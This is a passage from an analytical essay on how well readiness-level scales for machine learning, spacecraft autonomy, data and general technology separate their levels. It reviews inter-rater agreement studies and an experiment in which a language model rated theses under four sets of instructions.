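The MLTRL definitions separate some levels clearly. A project can't complete level 4 without real data from the intended use, and an auditor can check whether the data came from a simulator. Between other levels, the data barely change. Lavin and colleagues describe the data at level 3 as "for the most part consistent with Level 2", and they use the same phrase to compare level 5 with level 4.

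Level 3 differs from level 2 mainly in the quality of the code. At level 3, tests should "generally" cover the code, the documentation should be sufficient and the code should follow the team's own style rules. An auditor can examine all of these but can't say exactly what qualifies as level 3. If automatic tests cover 60% of a program, one reviewer might call that general coverage and another might not. Two companies with different style rules could also disagree about whether the same code qualifies.

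The data requirement can become easier as a project moves up the levels. A level 1 sample may consist of real data, whereas level 2 allows entirely simulated data based on assumptions about later use. This does little harm, since a simulator lets researchers create rare cases on purpose and the earlier experiments still count. But below level 4, a higher level doesn't mean the latest results came from more realistic data.

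The step from level 4 to level 5 is mostly an organisational change, in which the technology passes from researchers to a wider group. This can make the two levels hard to tell apart. For example, the developers of the airline's model for predicting pump failures could test it on real repair records and still not know which of the two levels it has reached.

| Fact about the project | Why it suits level 4 | Why it suits level 5 |
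|---|---|---|
| The tests used real records from two hangars | Level 4 requires real data | Level 5 requires mostly the same data |
| Planners have seen a demonstration, and one runs a sample script every week | Teams at level 4 build quick examples to explore possible uses | Teams at level 5 share the technology through demonstrations and scripts |
| A researcher, a planner and a programmer meet on Fridays | Level 4 is often the first contact with people outside research | Level 5 requires an interdisciplinary working group |
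| The researchers have drafted some product requirements | They may simply be ahead of schedule | Drafting these requirements belongs to level 5 |

In MLTRL, a project stays at level 4 until a review panel lets it graduate to level 5. This boundary works very well inside the airline, because the panel's decision has a date and a list of names. But a buyer who received the model, the data and every test result, without the minutes of the review, could only guess whether the project was at level 4 or 5. *RAIL* also criticizes MLTRL for relying on internal records that descriptions of a project rarely include.

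The airline could require a named product manager to accept responsibility for the model in writing before level 5 begins. Outsiders could then check who was responsible, but the signature would not be evidence that the model had become better at predicting failures.

### A repeated sentence in the STAR levels

The STAR levels for autonomous spacecraft have a plainer fault. In the 2022 text by Hobbs and colleagues, the requirement for the state of the code at level 7 repeats the one at level 3 word for word:

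| STAR level | Required state of the code |
|---|---|
| 3 | Maturing algorithms with early prototypes |
| 4 | All algorithms in prototype form |
| 5 | Complete prototypes of all algorithms |
| 6 | Code that complies with all flight standards |
| 7 | Maturing algorithms with early prototypes |
| 8 | Finished algorithms and interfaces |
| 9 | A run time assurance system "may be used" |

Taken literally, the definitions allow a team to reach level 6 with code that meets every flight standard and then satisfy level 7 with an early prototype. This is almost certainly a drafting error, because in Hobbs and colleagues' docking example, the satellite flies at level 7 with software that the team has already installed and tested on the flight hardware. Other parts of the level 7 definition closely follow the summary of MLTRL level 7 in their appendix, so they may have assembled the definition from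 several drafts.

The table has two smaller faults. The difference between having all algorithms in prototype form (level 4) and having complete prototypes of them all (level 5) is unclear. And no team can fail the requirement at level 9, because the word "may" makes using the system optional.

The evidence required to show that the system behaves correctly also doesn't increase steadily from level to level. At level 6 the code must have "fully met qualification criteria", including tests with abnormal inputs. Level 7 mentions only tests in specific scenarios, and level 8 again requires passing all the formal tests needed to qualify the system. A team that had met every criterion at level 6 would have little left to show at level 8 beyond passing the stress tests.

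The test setting separates levels 5 and 7 better, since level 7 requires a demonstration in the final environment. However, level 7 also accepts an environment that closely mimics the relevant features of the final one. Level 5 already allows drones or air-bearing tables that imitate a spacecraft's motion, so a good laboratory test might support a claim to either level. Stating that each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it would fix most of these problems, but not this overlap.

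On the separate trust scale, the test setting cleanly separates levels 5, 6 and 7. The trouble comes at the top. Level 8 needs the approval of "an operator", while level 9 requires that the community of operators accept the system universally. Suppose there are 200 operators, each with an independent 99% chance of accepting it. The chance that all of them do is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

Even an extremely popular system would therefore probably fail. A fixed share, such as 95% of operators in an anonymous survey, would be a demanding but achievable requirement.

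### Data levels that exist only as numbers

Lawrence's Data Readiness Levels set one of the clearest boundaries in any of these scales at C1, where data are ready to load into analysis software. An assessor can check this by trying to load them. After Lawrence converted his website of conference papers, he could load the data with a single command.

B1 is harder to verify because Lawrence defines it by whether the expert has a broad idea of the data's limitations. The analyst who discovered that a blank "fault" box in the airline's records has two meanings could rate them B1. If she left the company without telling anyone, her successor would have the same file without knowing about the two meanings. An assessor could inspect a written list of known limitations, and the list would stay with the data.

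Data can't pass or fail the levels between these points, because those levels have no definitions. Lawrence left them undefined to avoid being too fine-grained too early, which was sensible in a first proposal. But he also imagined a team refusing to deliver a product until its data were "at least B3". Two managers could accept that condition and later disagree about whether the data met it, with no definition of B3 to consult.

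### Ten technologies, five raters

Better-worded definitions don't guarantee that assessors will agree on a level. The most direct evidence is Townes's pilot study of a scale for all kinds of technology, *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity*. Universities want to know which of their inventions need more work before a company will license them, and Townes thought that NASA's definitions left too much to the assessor's judgment. He rewrote the definitions in general terms, gave examples for drugs, medical devices and other products, and added a level 0 for ideas.

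Townes then wrote summaries of ten technologies, each one or two pages long, altering some of them to cover a range of maturity. He invited 22 people with experience of assessing technology. Five responded and four of them rated all ten summaries, then rated them again at least two weeks later without looking at their earlier answers. The ratings of four technologies show the kinds of disagreement that arose:

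| Technology | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5, 9, 3, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 2 |
| 5 | 6, 7, 5, 5 | 6, 8, 6, 7 |
| 6 | 3, 5, 8, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 1 |
| 9 | 4, 5, 6, 9 | 3, 5, 5, 9 |

In the first round, the raters did not agree unanimously on any technology, and the highest and lowest ratings were about five levels apart on average. Among all pairs of raters who judged the same technology, 8 of 76 (11%) chose the same level, compared with the 10% expected if they had picked among the ten levels at random. In the second round, 14 of 60 pairs (23%) matched.

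Townes measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing tentative conclusions. Agreement between raters was −0.05 in the first round and 0.21 in the second. Comparing each rater's two rounds gave 0.53, so raters agreed with themselves more than with one another, though still not very well. One rater moved three of the ten technologies by five levels between rounds.

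Some of the disagreement persisted when the raters scored the same summaries again. One rater put technology 9 at level 9 both times, while another gave it a 4 and then a 3. The two probably read the summary or the definitions differently, rather than rating carelessly.

The wording may partly explain why the levels are hard to tell apart. The definitions of levels 4 to 8 require "sufficiently" tested prototypes with "promising" results, but give no threshold for either term. Level 7 requires a pre-production prototype and level 8 a production unit, a distinction that means little for software because every copy of a program is the same.

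Nobody rated the same technologies with NASA's own definitions, so the results don't really show that rewriting NASA's scale can reduce variation between individuals, although Townes concludes that they support this hypothesis of his. The study was also very small, and none of the six university licensing professionals he invited took part. Real assessors can read test reports and question the developers, so they may agree much more often than the study's raters did. Townes recommends a larger study with 10 to 30 raters from similar backgrounds and better training in the scale.

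### Would fewer levels help?

Townes also suggests merging his ten levels into five, by joining 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on. Applied to his published ratings, this would have raised the share of matching pairs from 11% to 18% in the first round and from 23% to 28% in the second. Random choices among five levels match 20% of the time, so the first-round raters would still have done no better than chance.

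Merging neighbouring levels helps when assessors hesitate between them. Here many of the ratings were more than one level apart, and merging pairs of levels can't reconcile a 3 with an 8. Merging also removes information, since a project that moved from level 4 to level 5 would no longer appear to have made progress.

Medical researchers have merged levels for a different reason. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, a 2025 review, treats levels 3 and 4 as a single prototyping stage. *Validating Digital Scribes* (2026), a review of programs that write up medical consultations, does the same. It explains that developers of clinical tools go back and forth between the two levels. This is a good reason to merge them, but different groups merge different levels, which makes their ratings harder to compare.

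### The same evidence at different levels

Reviews of medical AI now often give each published study a readiness level, and most of them write their own definitions. *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment*, a 2026 review, puts models tested on clinical data at TRL 5. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, which covers treatment with electrodes implanted in the brain, puts tests on past clinical data at TRL 4. Of its 239 studies, 201 used data from human patients, and at least 168 of those were rated TRL 4 or lower. A reader comparing the two reviews' levels could easily conclude that AI for surgery was further ahead, when the reviews had only defined the levels differently.

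In the review of brain-stimulation studies, two raters worked independently, and a senior reviewer decided when they couldn't agree. The procedure was careful, but the final ratings don't show how often the raters first disagreed. The review acknowledges that adapting an engineering scale to medicine involves "boundary judgements".

Even a high rate of agreement could partly reflect chance, because about 66% of the studies were at level 4. If two reviewers each gave that level to 66% of studies at random, they would both choose it for about 43% of them. Unlike a simple percentage, statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement.

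*Artificial intelligence for Traditional Chinese Medicine classic formula development* (2026) describes its rating method with unusual openness. All the authors received one draft rating and discussed it until nobody objected. The review gives no agreement statistic because it doesn't claim to have tested agreement, but it publishes the evidence for every score so that others can check it. This kind of consensus can correct one person's mistake, but it can also hide disagreement, because people who see a draft rating first may adjust their own to match.

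In *Gerontechnology Acceptance in Thai Older Adult Care Facilities*, specialists separately rated technologies for elderly people, then had one round of feedback, and the researchers took the median. The paper reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.71 and calls this acceptable agreement. But Cronbach's alpha measures whether raters' scores rise and fall together, not whether they match, so it is the wrong statistic for judging a boundary between levels. If one specialist rated three technologies 3, 5 and 7 and another rated them 5, 7 and 9, alpha would be 1 even though they disagreed about every technology.

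### The Unified AI Readiness Level

The Unified AI Readiness Level tries to make ratings more consistent with stricter rules. *RAIL* proposes it for a rater who has only a written description of a project, such as a thesis or a grant report. It combines the AI Watch version of TRL, MLTRL and the six dimensions of Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues. The level depends mainly on the most realistic setting in which the system has been shown to work:

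| Unified level | Required evidence | MLTRL level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Principles, without experiments | 0 |
| 2 | A concept and exploratory experiments on sample or synthetic data | 1 |
| 3 | Results on benchmarks or in a testbed, with defined measures | 2 |
| 4 | Parts that work together in a controlled environment | 3 |
| 5 | Tests on real, representative data in a relevant environment | 4 |
| 6 | A demonstration inside a larger workflow, with a handoff to product staff | 5 |
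| 7 | A prototype at work in the operational environment | 6 and 7 |
| 8 | A complete system that meets all its requirements, with any necessary certificates | 8 |
| 9 | Sustained operation with monitoring and maintenance | 9 |

The test setting is a sensible way to separate levels because written descriptions usually mention it and it means roughly the same thing in different fields. Accuracy would be a poor substitute because 95% might be excellent for one task and useless for another.

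Merging MLTRL 6 and 7 into unified level 7 removes the boundary between writing product code and connecting it to other systems, which outsiders can rarely see. But a team at MLTRL 6 may have excellent code that has never run in its operational environment, and so wouldn't meet the definition of unified level 7.

A rater who can't choose between two neighbouring levels must take the lower one, and plans don't count as evidence. The rater judges the evidence against what the developers claim, so a system tested only on tomatoes may earn a higher level if they claim it recognises only tomatoes than if they claim it recognises any fruit.

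The rater then looks for stated weaknesses in each of the six dimensions. Depending on its severity, a weakness caps the project at level 6 or level 4. In a regulated field such as medicine, a system without a stated certificate can't go above level 7. The result is

recommended level = min(evidence level, six caps, certification limit)

where a cap or limit of 9 has no effect. For example, a diagnostic program in routine use at a hospital might have evidence for level 9 and no stated weaknesses. If its description mentions no certificate, it gets min(9, 9, 7) = 7.

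These rules are clearly better than asking for a general impression, but some levels still overlap. A shadow test on live data is typical evidence for level 7 and also one of the tests at level 8. If the satellite's team had run a new cloud classifier this way for a month, the test alone wouldn't determine the classifier's level. The rule on ties gives level 7, but a rater who thinks the case for level 8 is clear won't apply that rule.

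The caps also favor descriptions that omit weaknesses, since a project loses levels only for the weaknesses its description mentions. *RAIL* defends this by arguing that a rater who has only a text shouldn't invent problems. That is reasonable for sorting old theses, whose authors didn't know about the scale, but applicants competing for funding would soon learn to leave weaknesses out. A funder could avoid this by requiring an answer on all six dimensions and treating a missing answer as a weakness.

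### One model, four sets of instructions

*RAIL* tests the scale on ten master's and doctoral theses in robotics and computer vision from a Mexican research centre. The language model Qwen3:32B rated each thesis four times. It used the original TRL definitions, then the AI Watch version, then the unified scale, each in a single prompt.

For the fourth rating, the researchers divided the work among a panel of eight separately instructed copies of the model. One copy judged the evidence and six others each looked for weaknesses in one dimension. An ordinary program took the minimum, and the last copy, the "chief expert", reviewed the result. It could lower the level but not raise it:

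final level = min(chief's level, recommended level)

The table shows how many theses received each level:

| Instructions | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL, single prompt | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4.7 |
| AI Watch version, single prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Unified scale, single prompt | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Unified scale, panel | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

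Three theses received ratings that differed by three levels depending on the instructions, even though the evidence in them was the same each time. Nine theses changed level between the original TRL and the AI Watch version, and all nine were rated higher under the AI Watch version. If the wording made no difference, upward and downward changes would be equally likely, and the chance of all nine going in the same direction would be about 0.4%.

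TRL and the single-prompt unified scale both average 4.7, but their levels match for only three of the ten theses. A research manager who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that the two scales were interchangeable.

The written justifications help explain the high AI Watch ratings. One thesis described an algorithm that had reconstructed the shape of a single object with a real stereo camera. The model rated it TRL 7, a prototype in its operational environment, even though it wrote that a test on one object left doubts about other cases. Another model, or a human expert with the same definitions, might have chosen a lower level because of those doubts.

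The panel found some weaknesses that the single prompt missed. In a thesis on detecting tomatoes, the author wrote that the classes in the real validation set were unbalanced. The single prompt gave the thesis level 5 with no caps, but the copy responsible for data quality quoted that sentence and capped the thesis at 4. Without that sentence, the thesis would presumably have stayed at 5.

In another thesis, a program that divides images into regions was publicly available on a cloud service. The copy judging the evidence proposed level 7, which *RAIL* calls debatable because a public web service is not the same as a trial with real users. A cap then lowered the level to 4 because of a weakness in a different dimension. The final rating looks cautious, but only because that weakness made up for a generous reading of the evidence. The chief expert was supposed to catch such readings, but it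 never lowered a level in the cases the researchers examined.

No human experts had rated the theses, so the experiment can't show which instructions gave the right ratings. *RAIL* argues that the AI Watch ratings are inflated, since student projects seldom get close to deployment. This is plausible for the group as a whole, but it doesn't establish the correct level of any one thesis, because a program could avoid inflation by giving every thesis a 4.

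The researchers used only one random seed, the number that fixes the chance element in a model's answers. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, and repeated runs would have revealed this. A second language model had summarised the experiments in each thesis beforehand and may have left out important details. The experiment is good evidence that a rating can depend heavily on the wording of a scale, but it does not show how accurate the ratings are.

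### Matching the experts

A comparison with human ratings exists for ordinary TRLs. According to *RAIL*, Betancourt and co-authors (2025) trained two language models on about 2,500 examples to build an assistant that works out a technology's level through conversation. When they tried it on eight real prototypes, it gave the same level as the experts for four, was one level off for three and was further off for the last.

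Eight cases are too few for a reliable estimate. With four exact matches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The models, LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so a new assistant might do much better.

The result is also hard to judge without knowing how often the experts would agree with each other. An assistant that matched an expert on half of such prototypes would be as good as a second expert if two experts also agreed on only half, but a poor substitute if they agreed on nearly all. A useful study would have several people rate each prototype before comparing their ratings with a machine's.

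Experts can also agree on a scale without agreeing on how to apply it. *RAIL* mentions a 2025 study by Sayyari and co-authors that drew up a nine-level ladder for clinical AI from a literature review and a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views. This method can produce definitions that most specialists accept, but finding out whether two hospitals would then give the same program the same level would take an experiment like Townes's.

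### Are the levels only for conversation?

Supporters of readiness levels can reply that the definitions don't need to be so precise. Lawrence wanted a common language for discussing data, and Hobbs and colleagues offer their definitions as a starting point for discussion. On this view, assigning a level is useful if it leads people to ask the right questions, even if they disagree about which level applies.

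Lawrence's imagined conversations are a good test of this defence. In one, a manager asks for the data's readiness level because her team can do nothing until the data reach B1, and she sees no money in the plan for getting them there. Her question works well without an exact definition of B1, because the natural reply is to ask what still needs doing. In another, someone warns that a department claims to have 10,000 datasets available, but only about 25% of them are at C1. That percentage does need an exact definition, because two people with different ideas of C1 would count different datasets.

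A third speaker says that a company-wide audit should bring the data to C1 by the third quarter, so the company can recruit statisticians. If the auditors have a looser idea of C1 than the person hiring, the statisticians will arrive to find data they can't load. A level's boundaries matter more when people rely on it without discussing it. Colleagues in a review meeting can ask each other what they mean, but someone who reads "TRL 6" in a funding application or a table of 239 studies usually can't ask the writer.

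The defence is also weaker for MLTRL. Lavin and colleagues call their scale a "lingua franca", but they also want it to provide a common metric across teams and industries, which means that different people using it have to get similar results.

It is also uncertain whether the levels improve conversations. Lawrence had already thought of his levels when he underestimated the work on his conference website, and he admits that he still hadn't taken the ideas seriously enough. One anecdote proves little, but it shows that someone can know the vocabulary without using it. Researchers could test the levels directly and fairly cheaply by giving several planning teams the same description of a project with hidden data problems, explaining the levels to half of the teams, and comparing how many problems each half found.

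Organisations can benefit from having two people rate a project separately before they talk. If one gives it a 4 and the other a 7, they can use the gap to identify which definition or fact to discuss, and if both ratings are recorded, later readers can see that the final number was in dispute. Keeping the same assessors also makes sense when tracking one project over time, since Townes's raters were more consistent with themselves than with each other. With a new assessor, a project could appear to jump two levels in a month when nothing about it had changed.
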